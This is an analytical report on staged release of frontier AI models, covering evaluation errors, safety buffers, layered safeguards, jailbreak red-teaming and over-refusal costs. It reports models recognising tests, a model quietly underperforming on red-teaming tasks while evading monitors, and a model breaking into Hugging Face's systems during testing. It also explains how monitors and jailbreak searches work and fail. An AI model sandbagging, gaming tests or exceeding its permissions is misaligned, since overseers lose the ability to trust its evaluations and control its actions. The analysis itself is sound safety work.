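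Better evidence on the second definition came about three months after release. The UK government's AI Security Institute had built a simulated company network called Zero Energy, with strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models broke in without human help in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. The institute had disabled the models' cyber safeguards, so the test measured the models' capability rather than what the public can do with the released version. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) also points out that the simulation had no security team watching and that a setup mistake gave the model a head start.

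### How tests go wrong

Most known testing errors make a model look weaker than it is, and the best documented is poor elicitation. *Frontier Lag* (2026) cites work by the evaluation group METR in which differences in elicitation affected results on some tasks much more than differences between model versions did. The paper argues that a capability claim applies only to one test configuration if it leaves out the tools, prompts and number of attempts.

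The number of attempts matters especially for long tasks. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete an earlier and easier 32-step simulated attack designed by the AI Security Institute, succeeding in three of ten attempts. At that success rate, a single attempt would fail 70% of the time, and three attempts would all fail about a third of the time. The institute also plotted progress against the amount of text the models had processed and produced, up to 100 million tokens (words or pieces of words), because a result at one budget may not hold at a larger one.

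Saturation can hide progress in a less obvious way. In 2025, OpenAI reported that its o3 and o1 models had both scored 59% on a virology test, which made o3, the newer model, look no better than o1. OpenAI had used a version in which the model chooses a single correct answer. When the test's makers used the harder version they recommend, in which the model has to find all the correct answers, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, suggest that the easier version may have reached its ceiling.

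Harder tests soon become easy for new models. OpenAI has retired the two evaluations it used to identify High capability in cybersecurity because models now score too highly on them. On a newer test of 262 program files, built from private software to prevent memorisation, Astra already solved 99% when given four attempts at each, so keeping a test private doesn't prevent saturation. Shanklin (2026) reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* that the AI Security Institute had expected the Zero Energy test to stay difficult for much longer than it did.

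A test can also contain a mistake. In one OpenAI biology test, models had to pick out the proteins that bind to a target. OpenAI wanted to conceal that each set of five contained only one correct answer, but some early versions of its models worked this out from a variable name in the test environment. This was one reason OpenAI retired the test.

Even a sound test measures only the model and tools available at the time. OpenAI describes its results as a lower bound because longer runs, fine-tuning or different scaffolding could reveal abilities its testers did not see. A negative result therefore becomes less reliable once people build better tools, as they did for GPT-4 Turbo, so a developer that sells a model for a year has to repeat its tests.

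Finally, models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, which makes their behaviour in tests a less reliable guide to their behaviour elsewhere. In simulated coding work, Astra's written reasoning showed this awareness in 9.6% of cases, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In tests for deception by Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, the rate for Astra was 41.1% at a high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the highest. These results don't show that Astra held back in the capability tests, but it can do so when instructed. Its accuracy on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge fell from 84.8% to 68.9% when OpenAI told it to underperform, and OpenAI thinks it probably could not reliably detect such underperformance.

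### What companies report

People outside a company can judge these errors only if it publishes enough about its tests. In June 2025, Stein-Perlman, whose case against staging relies on good testing, examined what OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had published and put the conclusion in the post's title, *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*.

Stein-Perlman's main complaint was that the companies reported strong results and then stated that their models were safe, without explaining how the results supported that conclusion. OpenAI's o3 did well on one of four biology tests and matched or beat experts on the other three. OpenAI still placed it below the danger threshold and did not say what result would have put it above. Anthropic argued that Claude Sonnet 4 was less capable than Claude Opus 4, which it suspected of being dangerous, but a model can be weaker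 than a dangerous one and still be dangerous. Stein-Perlman did accept that DeepMind's cyber scores were low enough to suggest that its model was safe.

The other complaint was that the companies did not try hard enough to draw out what their models could do. Anthropic got 0.21 from one of its models on a set of AI research tasks, although METR had already got 0.51 from the same model on those tasks. DeepMind first reported about 0.15 on a similar test, then about 0.72 after recalculating the score to allow several attempts. Stein-Perlman called these examples cherry-picked, because the published information did not allow a systematic comparison. They are evidence that large errors happen, but they can't be used to estimate how often.

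Reed, McCaslin and Righetti checked chemical and biological tests more systematically, comparing the spring 2025 reports on o3, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro with STREAM, a checklist of what outside experts need to know to interpret such tests. At least one of the reports met 16 of the 23 criteria at least partly. None gave full details of its elicitation or specified a result that would prove its conclusions wrong. These were among the most detailed reports available, so the average report was probably worse.

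Reed and colleagues also showed that leaving out a comparison can hide how capable a model is. Google had compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models on six tests. When the researchers added human experts' scores, the model was ahead of the experts on three tests and roughly level with them on the other three. The comparison is imperfect because the experts had taken a harder version of one test, but it makes Google's reassuring conclusion harder to accept without an explanation.

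*AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) argues that companies should publish test results from both before and after they add safeguards, because either result can mislead without the other. Tests without safeguards show how much harm an attacker could do after getting past them, while tests with safeguards show how hard they are to get past. These correspond roughly to *m* and *g* in the formula, so outsiders cannot estimate the risk if a company reports only one.

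*Mind the Mitigation Gap* (2025) compared OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o, which both scored 70–75% on a test of potentially dangerous chemistry knowledge. When the researchers rewrote the questions as openly dangerous requests, GPT-4o complied with half of them and o1 with fewer than 15%. The knowledge test alone would have made the two models look equally risky. The comparison is limited because the researchers had no access to versions without safeguards and used harmless-looking questions as a substitute. A low compliance rate is also weak evidence of how a model will respond to jailbreaks that nobody has invented yet.

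OpenAI's report on Astra addresses several of these criticisms. It gives a warning score for each main biology test and explains where the score came from. It adjusts for refusals, reports results from helpful-only versions on most tests for the Critical level in biology, and uses the harder form of the virology test. Outside testers also have better access than in early 2025. Bowen and colleagues found that outside testers at that time mostly worked with models whose safeguards were on. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, tested a helpful-only version of Astra before release.

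OpenAI also has not specified how many hardened systems would count as "many" in its definition of Critical. It admits that warning scores for the newest biology tests are hard to set, and bases them partly on a survey of 14 experts. Outsiders can now follow much more of the argument, but they still can't work out how often the tests would miss a real danger.

### Which errors a narrow stage could catch

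Some of these errors become easier to find once people outside the company use the model. Skilled early users bring their own scaffolding and spend weeks on problems that matter to them, so they may get more out of the model than its developer did. They also make far more attempts. If a model succeeds at something dangerous once in a hundred tries, ten test runs have about a 10% chance of revealing it, while several hundred attempts by customers almost certainly would. A model should also be less likely to treat real work as a test. OpenAI based its simulation on real coding sessions from several models, and signs of test awareness appeared in only 0.76% of cases in those sessions.

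Early users can discover a hidden capability only if the safeguards let them reach it. If a model refuses most dangerous biology questions, ordinary customers will learn very little about how well it could have answered them. A limited release meant to correct a mistaken capability test therefore needs some users who have fewer restrictions, as in a trusted access programme, and a reason to explore the dangerous subject.

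A narrow stage can also be too short to reveal what a model can do. A one-day stage would have ended well before Astra finished its 41 hours of work on the browser. A month is long enough for work like that, but not for scaffolding that someone invents a year later. Early users will find a form of misuse that the developer overlooked only by luck or because they know a field that the developer's testers did not.

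Giving outside evaluators more time would catch many of the same errors before any customer uses the model. Apollo had three days to test Astra. It concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it found were weak evidence, because the testing period was short and Astra often recognised that it was being tested.

Even when a model is already known to be dangerous, as Astra was, early users with access to its security functions could show how many hardened systems it can defeat and how reliably. Their findings would improve the estimate of *h* but would not lower *p*.

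## The safety buffer between measured capability and danger

A safety buffer allows for errors in a developer's capability tests. Suppose danger begins at 600 on some scale, and the developer treats every model that scores above 100 as possibly dangerous. This buffer is sixfold, because a test would have to understate a dangerous model's ability by at least a factor of six for the model to pass as safe. A larger buffer tolerates more error, but it also leads the developer to restrict more harmless models.

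### What the buffer has to cover

Part of the buffer covers measurement error, such as the effect of poor elicitation, and part covers what people add after release, such as better prompts and scaffolding. A developer can account for some of this during testing. Google DeepMind tries to equip its models with the kind of scaffolding that people are likely to build for them, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), which compares twelve companies' policies.

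The rest of the buffer covers capability gains before the next full evaluation, since developers update their models and release successors between evaluations. Anthropic's policy in 2025 required a comprehensive assessment only after a fourfold increase in effective compute or six months of other improvements. Effective compute is roughly the computing power a model would have needed if training methods had not improved. Anthropic could therefore release a successor with three times the effective compute based on older results.

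Each of these is a factor, so they multiply:

buffer ≥ measurement error × gains after release × growth before the next evaluation

If a test understates ability by a factor of 2, better tools add 50%, and the next model is three times as capable, the buffer has to be at least a factor of 9 (2 × 1.5 × 3).

When the condition holds, a model that passes its tests is below the danger threshold even if all three factors are as bad as the developer allowed for, so there is no missed dangerous capability for early users to discover. They may still find a jailbreak, but an attacker who used it would not get the kind of help that the threshold covers. In the formula, both *m* and *p* are close to zero.

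The buffer doesn't have to be perfect for this to work. If the 30-day stage from the earlier example finds 60% of flaws and safeguards fail 10% of the time, the stage breaks even when *m* is about 26% at *h* = 1,000, and about 2.6% at *h* = 10,000. A developer could perhaps defend the claim that its buffer fails less than a quarter of the time. For the more severe harm, it would have to claim that the buffer fails for fewer than about one model in forty, and current tests provide little basis for that.

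### Anthropic's sixfold buffer

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 19 September 2023, Anthropic (2023) aimed for a buffer of six times effective compute. It committed to testing after every fourfold increase in effective compute, even during training, and every three months to catch gains from fine-tuning and tools.

The buffer had to be larger than the testing interval. On the scale above, a model that passes one test at 99 may have reached 396 by the next. That score sets off the alarm but is still below 600, where danger begins. With a threefold buffer, danger would have begun at 300, and the model could have passed that point before anyone tested it again.

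Growth could use up a factor of four, which left only a factor of 1.5 to cover both measurement error and later gains. Anthropic reduced what that remainder had to cover by counting a model as dangerous if extra work costing less than 1% as much as its training would make it dangerous.

The policy also covered cases where the buffer failed. If a released model turned out to be more capable than the tests had indicated, and could reach the warning level, Anthropic would stop offering it to new customers and check existing uses for serious risks. Anthropic expected that the buffer would usually make it unnecessary to withdraw the model entirely. Turning away new customers limits risk more when the model has few existing ones, so releasing it to a small group first would have made this fallback more effective.

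Anthropic dropped the sixfold figure in October 2024 because the science of evaluations was not mature enough to predict precisely how large a buffer should be, according to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). Anthropic (2026) also acknowledges on its policy page that its tests in one domain were never explicitly designed to establish the sixfold buffer. The tests therefore could not fully support the figure even while it was in force. Anthropic considered the risk minimal because capabilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale, but warned that numerical predictions might become necessary later.

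The 2024 version instead required Anthropic to make a case that each model was sufficiently far from the threshold, with informal estimates of what further scaling and research would add. It also lengthened the interval from three months to six.

### Claude Opus 4 and the zone of ambiguity

Anthropic applied an unquantified buffer of this kind in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards called AI Safety Level 3. The safeguards included classifiers to block dangerous chemical and biological content, and stronger protection against theft of the model's weights. The relevant threshold was the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training make and use chemical or biological weapons.

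Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 could do this, but it could no longer rule it out. Under the policy, as METR quotes it, Anthropic could keep the lighter safeguards only while it was confident that a model was "sufficiently far below" the threshold, so doubt was enough to require the stricter ones. In practice, a buffer means that the developer acts on the most dangerous plausible reading of its evidence instead of the most likely one.

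Anthropic (2026) later described the problem more generally as a "zone of ambiguity". Its models pass most of the biology tests it can run quickly, so it can't argue convincingly that the risk is low. But passing those tests is not strong evidence that the risk is high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were still ambiguous. Such studies also take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish, so waiting for a better measurement can use up the buffer.

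Anthropic could apply the stricter safeguards early because it had been preparing them since 2023 and judged that their cost to the company was reasonable.

### What the policies require in late 2026

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, which took effect in July 2026, has no numerical buffer. Anthropic commits to publishing a report on its models' risks every three to six months, and a separate analysis when it releases a model "significantly more capable" than those it has already analysed, but it does not quantify "significantly". For known chemical and biological weapons, the company plans to maintain or improve the safeguards it introduced with Opus 4, so its protection no longer depends on showing that each new model is far from the capability threshold for those weapons.

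OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two thresholds, High and Critical, but it does not say how far below either a model must be. The second version, as METR quotes it, applies to any new release with a "plausible chance" of reaching a threshold whose risks OpenAI has not already addressed. The size of this buffer depends on what OpenAI finds plausible.

In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the framework. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites the early evidence about Astra and an incident in which an unreleased model broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during testing as developments that underscored the growing risks. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported that OpenAI had not been running its new monitoring on that model because it had underestimated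 what the model could do. This failure happened during internal testing and involved no outside attacker, but a buffer exists to prevent the same mistake. OpenAI had fitted its precautions to its estimate of the model's ability and left too little room for error. It now requires the monitoring, which uses about 20% extra computing, whenever it uses reinforcement learning to train models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol.

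Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, from 2024, accounted for growth in capabilities with early-warning evaluations designed to flag a model that might reach a danger threshold before the next round of tests. Version 3.0, which METR quotes, calls for a risk assessment at the first external release of a new frontier model, and another if a later version has meaningful new capabilities.

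Some companies set numerical rules for when to test. Microsoft runs a first check at least every six months, and the South Korean internet company Naver tests quarterly, or sooner if performance has increased sixfold. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for smaller developers, would require a forecast before each increase in scale, showing that the larger model will not cross a threshold the developer is unprepared for. These rules limit how much a model can grow between tests, but they don't specify how far from danger it must be at the start.

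### How large a buffer would have to be now

A developer could start sizing its buffer from the speed of progress. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. They therefore grow by a factor of 2^(t/3.6) over *t* months, or about 1.5 over two months and 3.2 over six. If growth were the only concern, a twofold buffer would be enough for a developer that tests every two months but too small for one that tests every six.

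Measurement error adds a lot to this. In January 2026, METR (2026) put the upper bound for Claude Opus 4.5 at 2.3 times its best estimate. For the next model, Opus 4.6, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reported an estimate of about 12 hours with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, which puts the upper bound at 5.5 times the estimate. The table combines these errors with growth and assumes that better tools add 50% after release.

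| Time until next evaluation | Growth | Buffer if error is 2.3 | Buffer if error is 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 1.5 | 5.1 | 12 |
| 3 months | 1.8 | 6.1 | 15 |
| 6 months | 3.2 | 11 | 26 |

Suppose a model becomes dangerous when it can complete 40-hour tasks. With the smaller test error and six months between tests, the developer would need a measured time horizon under four hours to be confident that the model would stay below that level until the next test. Testing every two months would raise that limit to about eight hours. These figures are cautious, because the test error and the gains between tests probably won't both be at their worst.

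Frequent testing can also increase the measurement error. Anthropic lengthened its testing interval from three months to six in 2024 because the shorter schedule had led to rushed work. At the rate METR measured for 2019 to 2025, which was a doubling about every seven months, the extra three months allowed a further 1.35-fold growth. At the present rate they allow 1.8-fold growth, so the longer interval makes sense only if it reduces the measurement error by a larger factor.

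Growth may also speed up. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI is accelerating the company's research. Its main finding, as summarised in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), is that capabilities there have advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Outsiders can't fully check this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. If time horizons began to double every 1.8 months, six months of growth would require a tenfold buffer before any allowance for error.

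A single release can also bring a larger jump than the average rate implies. Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5, and its estimated time horizon was about 2.4 times as long. At a doubling every 3.6 months, it would have been 1.6 times as long, although the measurements are noisy enough to explain the difference.

Task length is also only a stand-in for dangerous capability. Models have improved fastest on tasks whose answers a computer can check. They did much worse when METR asked them to design new evaluations, and its staff found none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). It is easy to check whether a software exploit works, so hacking ability may well grow about as fast as time horizons, but the laboratory skills that matter for biological weapons may grow at a different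 rate.

*General capability* (Lewis, 2026) raises the more basic objection that no measure of AI capability has units of constant size, the way a thermometer does. Going from two-hour to four-hour tasks might not help an attacker, while going from 20 to 40 hours might make a whole attack possible. A developer can therefore calculate a buffer in task length precisely and still not know how far the model is from danger. The developer would come closer to knowing by measuring growth on its own dangerous-capability tests, as long as those tests were hard enough to register the growth.

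### When the model is already past the threshold

Testing more often can't restore the buffer once a model has crossed the threshold, as Astra had in cybersecurity, according to OpenAI. If the tests understated Astra's ability, OpenAI would still know the model was dangerous but would underestimate *h*, the harm that a successful attacker could do.

A model can have a safety buffer in one field and none in another. OpenAI rated Astra High in biology, so its distance from the Critical level still matters there. In cybersecurity, Astra has no buffer because it is at the framework's highest level.

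Safety then depends on safeguards applied during use and on limits on who can use which functions. Anthropic's 2023 policy provided for both. It allowed the company to offer a dangerous capability to a small group of vetted users if they had a beneficial purpose that could not be separated from the danger.

The same policy also suggested a margin for safeguards. When Anthropic learned of a jailbreak that could enable catastrophic harm, it was to fix the problem promptly, for example in half the time in which such harm could realistically occur. This twofold time buffer begins only when the company learns of the jailbreak, so it doesn't cover the days or weeks in which an attacker uses the jailbreak unnoticed.

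## Preventing misuse while the model is in use

Once a developer knows that its model is dangerous, the risk of misuse depends on *g*, the chance that the use-time safeguards fail. OpenAI protects Astra with several layers of safeguards, so that one layer may stop an attacker who has got past another. A narrow stage is redundant here only if the developer can establish before wide release that the safeguards work, or can repair them quickly when they fail.

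### One request, several layers

Suppose an ordinary customer asks Astra to turn a newly discovered flaw in widely used server software into a working attack. OpenAI trained the model to refuse such requests, and trained it on adversarial examples so that it would keep refusing under pressure. The model can use only what is in the conversation to decide whether to refuse, so if the customer claims to own the server, it usually can't check.

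If the model starts to comply with a harmful request, activation classifiers may interrupt it. Activations are the numbers a neural network computes internally as it reads and writes text, and these classifiers look for patterns that tend to precede harmful output. When they find one, the system pauses the output while a separate check examines the content, then blocks the answer or lets it continue. This can help when a user has disguised the wording of a request, but a new kind of attack may produce patterns that were not in the classifiers' training data. According to OpenAI's system card for Astra, the company has to train the classifiers separately for each model and uses them only where the risk is higher.

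Two other programs screen conversations. A fast topic classifier checks whether each conversation concerns biology, chemistry or cybersecurity, without judging whether it is harmful. If it does, a slower model called a safety reasoner works out which type of threat, if any, the answer falls under, and blocks high-risk answers. For customers outside the trusted access programme, it also blocks some work that may be legitimate, such as large-scale searches for software flaws. The slower model reads only part of the traffic, which keeps costs down. But if the topic classifier mistakes the subject, a harmful conversation may never reach the safety reasoner.

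The last layer deals with accounts. When an account sets off enough warnings, OpenAI reviews it more closely, usually with software and sometimes with a person. The company can then monitor the account more, make the model refuse a wider range of the user's requests, remove the user's access to its most sensitive functions, or suspend or ban the user. This process takes longer than blocking an answer, so some harm may occur before the company acts.

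Account review is also the main protection against harm that is only visible across several conversations. OpenAI's threat model includes users who combine individually permitted steps across sessions, accounts and products. A monitor that reads one conversation at a time would miss this. OpenAI has extended monitoring beyond single conversations for accounts it already considers risky. But someone who spreads the work over several new accounts may not look risky in any of them, and someone who steals a trusted customer's account also gets its clean history.

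A business customer may serve thousands of people through a single account. OpenAI lets such companies attach an identifier to each person's requests. Without these identifiers, OpenAI may only be able to restrict an attacker by restricting everyone who uses that company's product.

How much a single failure matters depends on the type of misuse. In biology, OpenAI worries less about one leaked answer because it expects an attacker to need tailored help over many steps, each of which is another chance to detect the misuse. In cybersecurity, an attacker may need only one long session to get a working exploit.

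### Fine-tuning and released weights

Besides weakening the trained refusals, fine-tuning may change the activation patterns that the classifiers learned to recognise. The topic classifier and the safety reasoner can still check the text, as long as the developer runs the fine-tuned model on its own computers.

A developer that allows fine-tuning can check the customer's training data and test the finished model before the customer uses it, but both checks can miss problems. Training examples can look harmless individually, and a test covers only the requests it includes. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, based on two years of the institute's testing, lists fine-tuning interfaces among the kinds of access that may create hard-to-fix weaknesses. Withholding fine-tuning at first, as Stein-Perlman proposed, can therefore be worthwhile even if a developer monitors ordinary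 use well.

Released weights keep only one of these layers, the trained refusals, and users can remove those. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), the head of the institute's red team, estimated that open-weight models are about 15 times easier to break than closed ones.

### What a 91.5% refusal rate means

Astra refused 91.5% of adversarial cyber prompts (95% confidence interval 88.4–94.4%), and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59% (53.9–64.1%). These rates measure only the models' trained refusals. The intervals are far apart, so chance does not explain the difference.

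The choice of prompts explains some of the difference. OpenAI had attacker models write them to get past earlier GPT models, so Sol was bound to do badly. The effect is even clearer in biology, where the refusal rate on one set of high-risk prompts rose from 5.8% to 97.3%. These results are weaker evidence about attackers who develop their methods against Astra itself, although Astra also improved on earlier models in tests with attackers that adapt during a conversation.

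Even a high refusal rate offers little protection against someone who keeps trying. If attempts were independent, Astra would withstand ten in a row about 41% of the time (0.915¹⁰), and Sol about 0.5% of the time (0.59¹⁰).

Real attempts are not independent. The 8.5% that got through is a share of one set of prompts, not the chance that each new attempt will succeed. Someone who resends a failed prompt will probably get another refusal, while someone who has found a prompt that works can probably reuse it. Attackers also learn from refusals, so their later attempts are better than their first. The calculation could therefore overstate a clumsy attacker's chance of success and understate a skilled one's.

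The other layers improve the odds considerably. In a deliberately difficult test, GPT-5.6's monitoring system caught 94.8% of high-risk biology material and 80.6% of high-risk cybersecurity material, according to OpenAI's system card. If Astra's system also misses 19.4% of cyber cases, independently of whether the model refuses, only 1.6% of attempts would get past both the refusals and the monitoring (0.085 × 0.194). The chance of withstanding ten attempts would then rise from 41% to 85%.

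That second assumption is optimistic, because a capable attacker will look for something that defeats both layers at once. OpenAI tries to limit this risk in biology by training the model's refusals separately from the classifiers, so the two are less likely to share weaknesses.

Bans reduce the number of attempts an attacker gets. If every failed attempt had a 20% chance of ending in a ban, an attacker with an 8.5% chance of success per attempt would have about a 32% chance of succeeding before losing the account. With a 1.6% chance per attempt, that falls to about 8%. If there were no bans, or if new accounts were easy to get, a patient attacker in this example would eventually succeed.

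### Searching for jailbreaks before release

OpenAI used AI models to search for universal jailbreaks in Astra's complete set of safeguards. Running Astra for one measured part of this work took about 200,000 GPU-hours, equivalent to one A100, an older AI chip, running for almost 23 years. The figure excludes the computing used by the attacking models. OpenAI reported more than 700,000 GPU-hours for GPT-5.6, but it may have counted different things, so the lower figure does not show that it tested Astra less.

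In its search for jailbreaks, OpenAI had advantages over a real attacker, including access to Astra's private reasoning and to the internal rules behind the safeguards. OpenAI first tried jailbreaks from earlier testing, along with systematic variations on them. None produced a successful exploit on ExploitBench, but searches for new techniques found more jailbreaks that got Astra to help develop exploits. OpenAI introduced fixes for these and is still testing the fixes against adapted attacks.

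OpenAI tested such a fix on GPT-5.6. It took the best universal jailbreak it had found and measured how many hacking tasks the model would complete with it. With blocking switched off, the model completed 83.0%, almost the same as the 83.6% it completed without the jailbreak, so the jailbreak had not made it less capable. With the safeguards on, the jailbreak succeeded on 10% of tasks, and after further fixes it succeeded on none. This last result applies only to that jailbreak and doesn't show that the safeguards would stop a different one.

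Four private companies also tried to jailbreak Astra. OpenAI told them which layer had blocked each attempt, which ordinary customers don't learn. None of the companies found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for severity. To count, an attack had to get help that the policies forbid, and OpenAI then used ExploitBench to judge how much of its ability the model retained.

This is encouraging, but the testing of GPT-5.6 is a reason for caution. Four private companies had tested that model too, over more than a month, and OpenAI had dealt with everything they found by the time it launched. The AI Security Institute nevertheless found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of its own testing, often within hours, and they appeared to leave the model's hacking ability intact. OpenAI worked to fix the jailbreaks the institute reported, but the institute expected further testing to find similar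 ones.

OpenAI's system card for Astra does not report a comparable test of the safeguards by the institute. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) instead examines whether the model itself oversteps its instructions, with the cyber classifiers turned off. The institute, which has the best published record against OpenAI's previous model, has therefore not published a result for Astra's full safeguards.

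Automated searches also depend on the attacking model performing at its full ability. Kovacs (2026), in *OpenAI Finds GPT-6 Astra Quietly Holding Back on Internal Red-Teaming, Exploit Tasks*, reported that Astra had underperformed on safety research tasks, including red-teaming, and that OpenAI's monitors had mostly missed it. If a developer uses a model like Astra to attack its successor, a search that finds nothing is therefore less reassuring. The finding doesn't invalidate the tests of Astra's own safeguards, because Astra was the target in those tests.

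### How much effort a universal jailbreak takes

Since testers keep finding jailbreaks, the effort they need is a more useful measure of safeguards than whether they succeed. The AI Security Institute compared two leading models released six months apart in 2024 and 2025. An expert needed 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in the earlier model and more than seven hours in the later one, about 40 times as long.

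How much the time increased depends partly on what attackers already knew. The 10-minute attack used a publicly known weakness, while the later one required a new technique. If people share a new technique publicly, the time can shorten again, even after a developer's fix has lengthened it.

The improvement has also been uneven. Davies said finding a jailbreak took about five hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. The Decoder reported that in 2026 the institute needed only six hours to develop a jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but the institute could not verify how well the final version worked. By late 2025, the institute had found a weakness in every system it had tested, and almost no relationship between how capable a model was and how well it resisted attack. It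 concluded that protection depends mostly on how much work the developer puts into it.

Anthropic's work on classifiers shows what sustained effort can achieve in one area. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) introduced classifiers that Anthropic trains from written rules about permitted and forbidden content. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested several later versions by offering rewards to people who could break them. Participants had to obtain answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A jailbreak counted as universal if it produced all eight answers with at least half as much detail as an unprotected model would give.

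Participants found four universal jailbreaks in the older design, after an average of 27 hours each. They found one, after 100 hours, in a version that judges each answer together with the question. They found none in the final version after about 1,736 hours of combined work.

The last result is less conclusive than it sounds, partly because participants made only 198,000 attempts on the final version, compared with 695,000 on the older design. At the older rate, 198,000 attempts would produce about one universal jailbreak on average, with roughly a one-in-three chance of producing none. The researchers also changed the questions and the rewards between rounds. Participants had also found no universal jailbreak in an intermediate version, but experts outside the reward programme then found some, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

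Together, these results suggest that a well-funded developer can stop most amateurs from misusing a model in a narrow subject such as biological weapons, but not that it can stop experts from misusing one in cybersecurity, where legitimate and harmful work look much more alike.

### Can a developer know that its safeguards hold?

A developer can't know for certain that a model has no jailbreaks, because a failed search only shows that those testers didn't find one in the time they had. OpenAI accepts that some universal jailbreaks probably exist for any model of this kind, and aims to make finding them slow and expensive. Wide release can also expose a weakness that thorough testing missed, as it did with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. So Stein-Perlman's condition about jailbreaks is never completely met, and *g* depends on the attacker. It may be close to 1 for a patient expert and close to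 0 for a novice.

Red-teamers can look for jailbreaks without any release, which weakens this apparent case for a narrow stage. The AI Security Institute tested OpenAI's biology safeguards from May until August 2025. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) describes how the institute attacked prototypes, OpenAI strengthened them, and the institute attacked again. The teams met about once a week, and the institute produced more than a dozen detailed reports. It could see the monitors' reasoning, and OpenAI had switched off account bans for it, so it found more than most business customers would have.

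By the end, the institute could develop a universal attack only with sophisticated techniques and after triggering many warnings. An ordinary attacker who triggered that many would probably lose the account before finishing. This is a good argument for account enforcement. But the testers never faced a ban, so they did not test how quickly OpenAI would ban an attacker or whether the attacker could get around the ban with a new account. A narrow release stage could test this better if it included the closely watched group of untrusted users that Stein-Perlman suggested.

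How quickly a developer can patch a weakness depends on its type. When the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation reported two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent in 2025, OpenAI fixed them within one business day. Those flaws could have let an attacker take over another user's session, which is a different problem from a jailbreak. Some weaknesses in the biology safeguards needed only a product change, while others required training the classifiers further. For Astra, OpenAI is working with other companies on a common scale for rating jailbreaks, which could help its response team decide what to fix first.

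Patching a jailbreak quickly achieves little if attackers can quickly find another. The earlier formula was for a single flaw, so fixing it during the narrow stage prevented all *D* days of harm. Suppose attackers need *J* days to find another jailbreak each time the developer fixes one. They alternate between *J* days of searching and *D* days of access, so they have access for a fraction D/(J + D) of the time. Fixing the first flaw before wide release delays this cycle by *J* days, which on average prevents J·D/(J + D) days of harm instead of *D*.

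With *D* = 20, as before, if a jailbreak takes seven hours to replace, *J* is about one working day, and finding and fixing the first flaw prevents about 0.95 days of harm. A stage with a 60% chance of finding and fixing it prevents 0.57 days of harm on average but adds 0.6 days, so it gains nothing. If a replacement takes 100 hours, *J* is about 12.5 working days and the fix prevents 7.7 days of harm. For a known danger (*p* = 0.1 and *h* = 1,000), the net value of the stage is about −300 with a seven-hour replacement and +100 with a 100-hour replacement, compared with +840 when there is only one flaw.

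This complicates the redundancy argument. Better safeguards make a narrow stage less valuable by lowering *p*, but more valuable by making each fix last longer. A developer whose safeguards are defeated by a new jailbreak every day would gain more from strengthening them in general than from using a narrow stage to find individual vulnerabilities. Until it had strengthened them, it would need to keep the most dangerous functions restricted, because neither patches nor a month's delay would prevent their misuse.

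### What false alarms cost

A developer can make jailbreaks harder by refusing more requests, but some of those requests will be legitimate. In SecureBio's biology tests, Astra's safeguards refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought they should refuse, up from 66.2% for Sol. They also refused 4.7% of harmless requests, up from 1%.

The safeguards interfere much more with security professionals' work. With its standard safeguards, Astra completed only 2.4% of test tasks that involved writing a trial exploit to confirm that a flaw is real, which is a normal part of defensive work. With the more permissive safeguards for vetted defenders, it completed 92%. OpenAI also warned that its checks might interrupt people whose work has no obvious connection to cybersecurity, especially during long tasks.

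Mistaken refusals are more likely to interrupt long tasks because each request adds another chance of error. Anthropic's first published classifiers refused 0.38% of ordinary traffic, and the latest version in the study by Cunningham and colleagues flagged 0.05%. If a task consisted of 100 separate requests and the refusals fell on them at random, the older classifiers would interrupt about 32% of such tasks and the newer version about 5%.

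Even the lower rate makes automatic bans risky. At 0.05%, a million requests would lead to 500 refusals. If ten of those requests came from people trying to build a weapon, at least 490 of the refusals would affect other people. A developer therefore needs more evidence than a single refusal before banning anyone, and gathering it gives a real attacker more time.

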